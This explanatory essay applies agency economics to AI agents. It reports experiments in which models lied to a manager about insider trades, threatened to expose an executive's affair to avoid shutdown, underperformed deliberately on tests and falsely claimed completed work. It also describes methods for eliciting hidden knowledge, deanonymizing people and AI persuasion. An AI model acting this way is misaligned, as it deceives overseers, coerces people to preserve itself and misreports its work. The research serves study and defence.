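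Hidden information can produce a rent by itself. Suppose a firm wants a job done that is worth 600 dollars to it. The contractor's cost is either 100 or 300 dollars, with equal odds, and only the contractor knows which. If the firm offers 100, it gets the job done half the time and earns 250 on average. If it offers 300, it always gets the job done and earns 300, so it offers 300. A contractor whose cost is 100 then collects a rent of 200 because the firm doesn't know the contractor's cost.

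Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A good find is worth 2,000 dollars and a poor one 500. A miner who works hard makes a good find two times in three, and one who shirks makes one only one time in three. The employer sees the gold but not how hard the miner works. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard, so he shirks. Because he has no other job to go to, the employer pays him nothing and expects 1,000 dollars.

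Suppose, to change one of their figures, that hard work costs the miner the equivalent of 100 dollars. It raises his chance of a good find from one third to two thirds, so he will work hard only if a good find earns him a bonus of at least 300. With that bonus he receives 200 on average, and the employer keeps 1,300. An employer who could watch him work would pay him 100 and keep 1,400. The extra 100 the miner receives because he can't be watched is his rent.

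The miner keeps this rent because he can't pay a fine for a poor find, or because the employer has nobody else to hire. Poor monitoring alone wouldn't create it. If the employer could fine him 100 dollars for a poor find and pay him 200 for a good one, the miner would still work hard, but his average pay would only just cover his effort.

### Why a supervisor can't simply look

Rauba and colleagues argued in January 2026 for analysing systems of AI agents in these terms. One of their premises was that checking takes a lot of work, because a supervisor would have to take in every document, tool call and step of reasoning to be fully informed.

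A human supervisor is limited mostly by time, since there is little point in delegating a task that takes longer to check than to do. The reasoning a model writes down may also differ from the process that produced its answer. A supervising model can read for longer, but its context window is also limited, and models tend to lose track of facts in long texts. Some relevant facts will therefore be known only to the subordinate agent.

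Rauba and colleagues define scheming as deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping relevant information to serve an aim that differs from the supervisor's. They call it a rational response to imperfect monitoring, and they think AI researchers have invented new names for old problems. "Covert subversion", where a model works against its principal now and hides it, is hidden action. "Deferred subversion", where a model behaves well to win trust it will exploit later, is hidden information about what kind of agent it is.

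These are old problems with old remedies, such as the miner's bonus, but it is less clear what would serve as a bonus for a language model. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train models to maximise an objective, so the assumption that agents maximise something fits models better than it fits people. But the objective a developer chooses for training may not be the one the model pursues afterwards. The mine owner can offer a bonus because he knows the miner wants money, whereas a developer who doesn't know what a model is pursuing can't tell which reward would keep it honest.

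*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on both the economics and the common law of agency. The common law generally requires human agents to tell their principals facts the principals would want to know, and courts can make disloyal agents hand over what they gained. An AI system has no money for a court to take, so any such financial pressure has to fall on the people who build or operate it.

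### Whether smarter agents make the problem worse

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that decades of economic research on agents give no sign that agency problems grow as agents become more capable. He was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had warned that people might gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets or seek influence for themselves. Hanson read this as a prediction that agency failures would become large enough to leave people worse off than if they had no agents.

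According to Hanson, the literature has found many factors that make agency problems worse, including more hidden information and action, noisier results, impatience, risk aversion, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. Intelligence is not one of these factors, and the standard models assume agents who reason perfectly but typically earn only modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

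Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, replied that Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusual rents. He told them he expected rents of the ordinary size, which AI systems could accumulate until they had more influence over the future than people do. Agency theory covers how much rent an agent can extract, but not what the agent does with it. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, the employer's loss doesn't count as a rent.

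Carlier and Davidson also pointed out that the principals in these models are as perfectly rational as the agents and know every action the agent could take. Many fears about AI concern actions that nobody thought of. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. One reader objected that they hadn't described how they searched, which matters because much of their case rests on what they didn't find.

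In the comments, Hanson called this a generic complaint, since any theory's assumptions can be questioned. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so if economists were missing something important by leaving this out, the critics should build models that show it. Carlier and Davidson answered that such models teach little, because assuming that the principal overlooks a harmful action leads almost directly to the conclusion that the agent takes it. They said the real uncertainty is whether the principal will overlook the action.

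The theory leaves open whether smarter agents make agency harder. Hanson says they are no worse "all else equal", but a smarter agent usually notices more than its principal does. Intelligence could therefore make agency harder through hidden information, which is on Hanson's own list of factors. In the other direction, Carlier and Davidson mention that software is easy to copy, so AI agents may face more competition than human workers and earn less rent. But copies of the same model may also coordinate more easily, and coordination is on Hanson's list too.

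The two sides also discussed what a rent would mean for an agent that receives no wage. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take the place of money, but note that a system may be unable to keep anything if its operator switches it off after each task. They first wrote that AI agents "will" extract rents, but changed this to "could" after the researcher Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring alone would produce any.

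Phelps and Ranson reported in a 2023 comment under Hanson's post that agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more when the information asymmetry changed, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its training. Two models are too few to establish how capability affects such failures.

### The guarded vault

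An agent earns a rent by pursuing its own interests, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a system could keep its developers uninformed even if it had no interest in doing so.

In their example, an AI system runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or point the camera at a picture of the diamond, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

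To predict that video correctly, the system has to take the tampering into account. It therefore holds a fact that the developers can't see and that would change their decision. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report such facts. The developers could install more cameras, but the system would still be searching for plans that look good on all of them.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. The developers train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope it stays honest in cases they can't judge. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

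- The direct translator works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and puts that into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Both reporters give the same answers when people can tell what happened. But when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Correct labels in the training data don't distinguish the two, and mistaken labels favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 training cases and get 10 wrong, the direct translator matches 990 of their labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. More careful labelling can at most make their scores equal.

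The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator relies on the video, so it gives the same answers in both worlds. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter could also vary its answers in response to a hidden detail unrelated to the diamond.

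Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. Rewarding true answers can make a sufficiently capable and well-informed system honest on questions the evaluator can check, but problems arise with questions outside the training data.

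Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper proves that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every model that does as well as possible across all conditions will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training can still produce a model that imitates the evaluator.

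The second result shows only that training "can" do this, not how often it does. It applies to methods that score a model on its behaviour alone and do not favour some equally capable models over others. Friedl and colleagues suggest trying to reward a model partly for what researchers find inside it, which might avoid the problem. Sharing the raw data would not be enough. In another of their examples, a person receives the same laser measurements as a drone but can't interpret them, so the drone still has a better idea of what is in front of it.

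Rewarding correct answers wouldn't solve the vault problem either, because the developers would reward answers that look correct to them, and the human simulator produces those. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems withhold what they know.

### A trader with an inside tip

The best-known early experiment dates from 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 trade shares for an invented company. GPT-4's manager wrote that the company was in trouble and needed better results soon, and GPT-4 searched for promising trades without success. Then a colleague told it about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

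The agent made the trade anyway in about three quarters of the runs. In roughly nine out of ten of those, its report to the manager gave some other reason, such as market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said no. Nobody had told it to use the tip or to lie. In written reasoning that it took to be private, it sometimes noted that the manager must not learn the real reason.

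Whoever sold the shares didn't know about the merger, and the manager could see the trade but not the reason for it. A firm that checked only its agent's profits would have been pleased, even as its legal exposure grew with every such trade. The report that should have alerted the firm to the problem was false.

The researchers applied the pressure deliberately, and forbidding illegal trades in the instructions made GPT-4 much less likely to make them. GPT-4 is also several generations old. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, used the same scenario to test probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a later model from Meta. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Across the deception tests, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat. So at least in these scenarios, the operator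 could have found signs in the model's internal activity of what it concealed from the reader of its report.

A still later model, OpenAI's o3, hid a different kind of knowledge, about its own performance. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, cite a case in which o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional test of its abilities and denied it when asked.

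### An executive's affair

In an experiment that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025, an AI agent used a secret as a threat. The agent could read and send email for an invented company and had instructions to pursue a particular goal for it. From the messages, it could learn that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon, which left it a few hours to act.

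Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario, so the researchers tested them in an adapted version, where o3 made the threat in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

A blackmailer has to tell the victim what it knows, whereas a negotiator can use a buyer's limit without revealing that it knows it. The blackmailer's threat works only as long as others don't know. The agent in this test had read the email as part of its job, using access the company gave it, so rules against outsiders breaking in would not have helped.

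Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The few relevant emails appeared close together, and the researchers had closed off most of the agent's other ways of keeping its job or pursuing its goal. The model may have been completing the story the emails suggested. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged both points and said they knew of no such case in real use. They defended the experiment as a search for possible failures before agents get more access and less supervision. They also noted that many of the models had recognised in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong.

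They also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55 per cent of runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded it was in an evaluation. This suggests that an artificial scene can make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers did not assign those conclusions at random, so whatever led the model to one of them may also have affected whether it blackmailed Kyle.

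In this study, o4-mini almost never resorted to blackmail, even when it faced a goal conflict or a threat of replacement. Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that such behaviour can be avoided only when an agent faces neither is therefore too strong. The models' aims also came at least partly from their instructions, which gave them a goal and told them to pursue it.

Later models did better in tests of this kind, and Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved in them. It also reported that the model often recognised the tests as tests, and that suppressing the internal signals linked to this recognition made it misbehave somewhat more in some cases. The improvement is probably partly real, but a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested.

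### The only agent with the map

The trader and the email agent both faced a crisis. Huang and colleagues tested a more ordinary arrangement, in which agents work in a chain and each relies on the previous agent's report. In one of their simulations, a relay of drones, only one agent had the map. That agent gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, or 56 per cent.

The agents further along couldn't check the values against a map of their own, so they couldn't tell a false report from a true one. A false value could be an honest mistake, so the count alone doesn't prove that the agent was misreporting to raise its own payoff.

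One way to test for strategic misreporting is to check whether an agent's errors mostly favour its own interest. Careless errors should go against that interest about as often as they favour it. Another is to change the payoffs so that honesty is the agent's best strategy, and see whether the errors stop.

The design has some strengths. The researchers fixed the environment completely, repeated each condition, and scored the results with a measure defined in advance rather than asking the agents what they had done. Across their tests of agents exploiting incentives, they found that warnings and appeals to behave fairly were often not enough to stop the behaviour while the rules still rewarded it, just as a request from his employer would not make the miner work harder.

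### From staged scenes to working systems

A staged scenario can show that a model is able to hide what it knows from its principal and will sometimes do so without being told to. It can't show how often this happens in real use. Suppose one office assistant in a million finds a compromising secret while facing replacement. A model that blackmails in 96 per cent of such cases would then do so in about one deployment in a million, and a model that blackmails in 1 per cent of them would do so in one in a hundred million. Nobody knows how common such situations are, and their frequency will change as firms give agents more mailboxes to read.

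Researchers have also found concealment they had not staged. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that made up a report of search results which, as far as it could tell, the user could not check. It also cites o3's false claims to have completed tasks, and models that came across leaked answers to a coding problem and used them without saying so. These cases are much less dramatic than blackmail but closer to what a firm should expect from an agent at work. The principal gets a report that looks fine, while the agent has information that would change how the principal reads it.

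### Drawing out a known secret

If agents conceal things, their principals need ways to find out what they know. Testing such methods on an ordinary model is difficult because nobody can be sure what it is hiding, or whether it is hiding anything. Cywiński and colleagues therefore trained models to use a particular secret and deny having it. They made three kinds:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
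- One follows an instruction that arrives in an encoded form, such as to answer in three sentences, and never reveals it.
- One answers personal questions in ways that fit a user of a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

The third kind is closest to the commercial worry that a shop's assistant might adapt its advice to something it has learned about a customer, while every answer truthfully appears merely helpful. In the experiment, the model's training conversations never stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it from which answers fitted.

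A second, smaller model served as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess it, with one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The researchers compared methods by how much each improved the auditor's guesses.

The auditor did best by writing the start of the model's answer. If the auditor asks for the secret and the reply already begins with "My secret is", the model tends to complete the sentence. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own also worked, perhaps because its secrecy training applied mainly when it wrote as the assistant. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

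The secret word was much harder to extract. Nearly every method failed when the auditor asked for it directly, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Results improved when the researchers combined the best methods with a request for the word in another language. In the other two cases, methods that read the model's internal activity helped, but less than writing the start of its answer for it. A model may be able to refuse a question without calling up the secret, which would leave little for these methods to find.

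In an earlier draft, reading the model's internal activity had looked far more effective at uncovering the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues found that this was because they had trained the model on little besides the secret, so its internal activity leaned towards the secret whatever it was doing. The advantage shrank once they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, so an auditor who had relied on the first result would have overrated the method.

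Operators who run a model themselves can look for its secrets by writing the start of its answers or reading its internals, but a customer talking to a shop's assistant usually can't do either. Cywiński and colleagues note that even outside auditors generally see only a model's inputs and outputs. A real auditor also would not know in advance that the secret was a word or a gender.

Casademunt and colleagues found a more natural case in models from Chinese developers. These models learned in training to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, they often refuse to answer or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. The concealment serves the developer and leaves the user uninformed, so the agent has not escaped everyone's control.

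The researchers generated 960 questions on twelve subjects and kept the 100 that one of the models, Qwen3-32B, answered least accurately. They used 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. Because they picked questions that produced falsehoods, the results don't measure how often the model misleads people in general. They took the true answers, more than 1,500 facts, from an uncensored model and had another model check them, so some errors may remain.

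Three approaches most reliably produced more truthful answers: having the model continue a plain text instead of replying in a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers to other questions, and training it further in honesty on unrelated subjects. The strongest approaches also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. None of them removed every falsehood. The plain-text approach drew out the most facts partly because it produced longer answers, and some of those answers also contained false statements, presented as what a censored model would say.

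Detecting the falsehoods was easier than preventing them. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer and asked whether it was true, the model judged almost as well as an uncensored one. A user could try that check without special access. It might not work on a model trained to defend its earlier answers, and GPT-4 usually kept to its earlier account when its manager asked about the merger.

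## Tests of what systems infer about people and what it gains them

One of the secret-keeping models hid a user's gender, which it had learned in training. A deployed assistant would have to infer such a fact from what the person writes. Several research groups have measured how well language models do this, and others have tested how much personal details help a model change someone's mind. Models are good at inferring these details, but in the largest persuasion trial, having them helped very little.

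### Guessing what people never wrote

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how much language models can infer about the author of a text. In one example, a commuter complains online about an intersection where she always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". She doesn't name her city, but GPT-4 correctly inferred that it was Melbourne, where hook turns are particularly common.

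The researchers took 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments and recorded each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status wherever they could. Then they had nine models guess the same facts. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the researchers' answer 85.5 per cent of the time. One of its top three guesses matched 95.2 per cent of the time. It was right about sex in 98 per cent of cases, location in 86 per cent and income in 62.5 per cent.

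Staab and colleagues estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. At that rate, the labelling they spent 112 hours on would take the model 28 minutes.

The accuracy figures need some care because the researchers scored GPT-4 against their own guesses and never asked the Reddit users for the truth. The 85.5 per cent figure is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader who was fairly sure. Of 4,160 facts (eight about each of 520 people), the researchers were sure enough to score only 1,066, about a quarter. They had also picked forums where people were likely to give away personal details. Income is probably the fact on the list that would interest a seller most, but the researchers were reasonably confident of it for only 40 people, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 25.

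The models were at a disadvantage in one respect because they saw only the comments, while the researchers could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from, such as one about Houston.

Newer systems score about the same or slightly higher. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite a 2025 study by Yuntao Du and colleagues in which four language-model agents working together extracted personal attributes with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. Du's study and the earlier one used different data, so the figures don't show how much the models improved.

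### Why leaving a fact out doesn't keep it private

People usually keep a fact private by not mentioning it. This works only if the fact doesn't influence anything else they write. Facts like where they live influence nearly everything, including the slang they use, the traffic they complain about and the shops they recommend. They can't easily tell what these details imply to a reader who knows about traffic rules like hook turns, local drinks and school calendars everywhere.

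Staab and colleagues tested this by running the comments through a commercial tool that blanked out places, names, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 per cent to 55 per cent, which is still high given that the tool had removed every place name it detected. The tool helped most with facts that people had stated more or less outright, where accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 78 to 64 per cent on facts that the researchers had needed some reasoning to work out.

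Facts that are harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. Suppose a site has a million users, and one of them mentions that she lives in Melbourne. If one user in 100 lives there, that leaves 10,000 people. If she is also a nurse, as one in 50 are, that leaves 200. If she has twins, as one in 40 do, that leaves five, and if she owns a dog, as one in five do, she is probably the only one left. This assumes the four traits are unrelated, but the same thing happens with real records. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population.

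A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated this with a friendly chatbot that had a hidden instruction to find out where its users lived, and their age and sex. It guessed right 59 per cent of the time over 224 conversations. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were 20 invented people instructed not to reveal these facts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well this would work on real people.

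### Putting a name to an account

Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could put a name to a profile of an anonymous stranger, which would make the profile much more useful to a stalker, an employer or a marketing firm.

Researchers started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then had an AI agent search the web to identify the users. The agent named 226 people correctly (67 per cent), named 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each search cost between one and four dollars. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, the agent identified between 25 and 52 per cent of them, and 72 to 90 per cent of the names it gave were right.

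Another test used interviews with people who had expected some privacy. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, with some details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 of them who had talked about their past research. Lermen and colleagues judged that it got nine right and two wrong. It abstained or refused in the other 22. They had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

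They also tried to find the Hacker News accounts belonging to 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 candidates. They set their system to leave out uncertain matches so that 99 per cent of its answers would be right, and it found 45 per cent of the accounts. An older method that compares lists of attributes found 0.1 per cent.

People are easier to find the more they write. One test matched Reddit users across film forums. With 90 per cent of its answers right, the system found 3 per cent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

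Someone who links to her LinkedIn page on her profile isn't trying to hide and probably writes less guardedly than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may therefore overstate how many people a system could identify. But they argue that the rate of wrong answers should carry over to real life, because a well-calibrated system should be no more likely to guess wrongly about ordinary accounts.

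An identification is harder to trust when most of the accounts have no match. In the LinkedIn test, every profile had one. Using separate Reddit data, the researchers estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9 per cent of the matches with 90 per cent of its answers right. Among a million accounts, that would mean finding nine of the 100 matches and wrongly matching only one of the other 999,900 accounts. The test included only about 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to establish an error rate of one in a million. Anyone searching on that scale should treat a name as a lead to check, since a wrong one could harm someone who never wrote the posts.

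### What personal details add to an argument

An AI model that has a person's age, job and politics can try to pick the argument most likely to persuade them. To find out how much this helps, researchers have to compare how persuasive the same model is with and without those details.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in short online debates on 30 US political and social questions, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six details about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They then measured how far participants had moved towards the opponent's side.

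GPT-4 with personal details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with human opponents who had no details. GPT-4 without details raised them by 22 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the details than without them.

The details may have made GPT-4 more persuasive, but the evidence is inconclusive. Only the version that had them clearly beat the humans. Measuring their effect, however, requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other, and only 150 people debated each one. The odds of someone coming round to GPT-4's side were 49 per cent higher with the details, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher. If 30 people in 100 would have come round without the details, the best estimate with them is 39, and anything from 29 to 49 is plausible.

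The original 2025 paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In an *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported that they had miscalculated the P value and that the correct value was 0.07. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personal details gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study, with enough people to measure a small effect. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average version of the AI moved their ratings by 9.4 points.

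The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest gave the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it. The other two added nine facts, including age, education, party and how much the person trusted AI. One of these trained the model on conversations that came with these details, and the other used a second model to pick, from several drafts, the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that person. Across all three, personal information added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point.

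Other changes to the AI generally made a bigger difference:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Reply-picking model trained for persuasion, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
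| Reply-picking model trained for persuasion, with open-source models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The effect of scale is less certain than the effects of changes the researchers assigned at random, because it comes from comparing models of different sizes. Still, telling a model to use facts had about five times the effect of giving it information about the listener.

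### Why the two trials seem to disagree

The correction removed much of the disagreement. The interval that Salvi and colleagues now report easily includes a gain as small as the one in the larger trial. Their best estimate is still much bigger, though, and chance may not fully explain the difference.

The amount of personal information can't explain the difference, because the effect was smaller in the larger trial, which supplied more. The range of topics might explain it. Knowing someone's age may suggest a good argument about pensions but not about defence spending, so an average over 707 issues will include many where personal details don't help. That average is also a better guide to what a campaign could expect across many issues.

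Message length may matter more. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left room for perhaps one argument, so it was important to choose the right one. The models in the larger trial could offer several arguments over a conversation that averaged seven turns, and one of them was likely to suit the listener even without personal details. Neither trial varied both message length and personal details, so this remains a guess. The outcome measure doesn't explain the difference, because both trials asked people for their views immediately afterwards.

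Both trials also underestimate the value of knowing the listener, because the models without a file could still read what people typed. A woman who writes that her mother has waited a year for an operation has told the model a lot about how to persuade her to support more health spending. The trials measured only the value of having information before the conversation starts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of the extra effect may come from adapting to the listener, and some from the conversation containing more material.

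Other results from that study suggest that adapting to the listener wasn't the main reason the model was persuasive. Telling the model to draw out the listener's views before arguing, or to appeal to her moral values, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

### How AI beat the professionals

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled people to find what, other than personal information, might mainly explain a model's persuasiveness. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and three of the experiments used ten UK policy questions. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours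 of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

On the same kind of 100-point scale, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points and the debaters by 8.3. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their score rose to 9.7, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

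The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI could still read everything its listener wrote, and its conversations lasted about as many turns as before. If its advantage had come mainly from what it inferred about the listener, it should have kept more of that advantage, although shorter messages also gave it less room to use those inferences.

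Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims changed more minds. But the restriction changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The human persuaders' own accounts fit the explanation. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

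The trials did not compare the AI with and without personal details, so they don't measure how much such details would have improved its performance. They do point to a different imbalance, in knowledge of the subject rather than of the person. A listener can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Whether people felt a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to whether its claims were false. In the 2025 study, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the conditions designed for maximum persuasion, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

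### From opinions to actions

In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, people received a bonus of one pound and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more, and those who talked to the canvassers gave 7 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves.

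These effects faded. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what those people gave. The AI's effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

None of these trials tested whether personal details change what people do. Lermen and colleagues mention an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents gathered public information about people and used it to write them deceptive emails. People clicked the links in these emails about as often as links in emails written by human experts. That suggests personal information has a practical use, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the information and how much from good writing.

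### When knowing the person pays

In political persuasion, general skill matters more than knowledge of the target. One reason may be that people don't differ much in which arguments move them. Suppose half of a group would shift 11 points after an argument about cost and 9 after one about fairness, and the other half the reverse. A system that knows nothing about them would shift opinion by 10 points on average with either argument. If personal details let it pick the better argument for each person 70 per cent of the time, the average would rise to 10.4 points, and perfect knowledge would raise it only to 11.

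Personal information could be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for tailoring arguments to them. In the 2025 study, the average version of the AI moved people who had initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for everyone, partly because they had further to move. A campaign might benefit from this if it could identify such people from their old posts. The trials can't show this, because the researchers, not the AI, decided who took part.

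The result also doesn't carry over to reservation prices, or to secrets such as an affair, which a blackmailer can use without persuading anyone of anything. Suppose the seller who will accept 400 dollars faces equal numbers of buyers with limits of 600 and 1,000. It earns an average of 300 per buyer above its minimum if it can't tell them apart and 400 if it always can, a gain of a third. If its estimate is right 70 per cent of the time, it earns only 310. An estimate that is right less than two thirds of the time is worth nothing, because the seller does best by asking everyone for 1,000 anyway.

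## Trading records: machines that know a price first

A trading firm that sees a share price jump on one exchange can be almost certain that an older price on another exchange is out of date, whereas a seller who estimates the most a buyer will pay is often wrong. The firm's head start may last only a few millionths of a second, but exchanges record the time of every order so precisely that researchers can calculate what the head start is worth and who pays for it.

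### Why everyone pays for the informed trader

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed how traders with private information raise the cost of trading for everyone else. A dealer sells at one price, the ask, and buys at a lower price, the bid. The gap is the spread. Some customers know what the asset is worth, and others trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. The dealer can't tell them apart, and competition from other dealers leaves it with no profit on average.

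Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100 dollars, with equal odds, and a share m of traders know which. They buy if it is worth 100 and sell if it is worth 0. The rest buy or sell at random. If the asset is worth 100, a fraction m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2 of all traders buy. If it is worth 0, only (1 − m)/2 buy. These fractions add up to 1, so when someone buys, the chance that the asset is worth 100 is (1 + m)/2. A dealer selling to that buyer gives up an asset worth 50(1 + m) dollars on average, and has to ask that much to break even. By the same reasoning, the dealer bids 50(1 − m), so the spread is 100m.

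If 10 per cent of traders are informed, the dealer asks 55 dollars and bids 45. An uninformed buyer pays 55 for something worth 50 on average, and an uninformed seller gets 45 for it, so each loses 5. An informed trader gains 45. Among 100 traders, the 90 uninformed ones lose 450 dollars in total, and the 10 informed ones gain the same amount. The money passes through the dealer, so the uninformed traders lose it without dealing with an informed one. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older account of the dealer's business, according to which a dealer can survive only by earning more from people who need to trade than it loses to people who know something.

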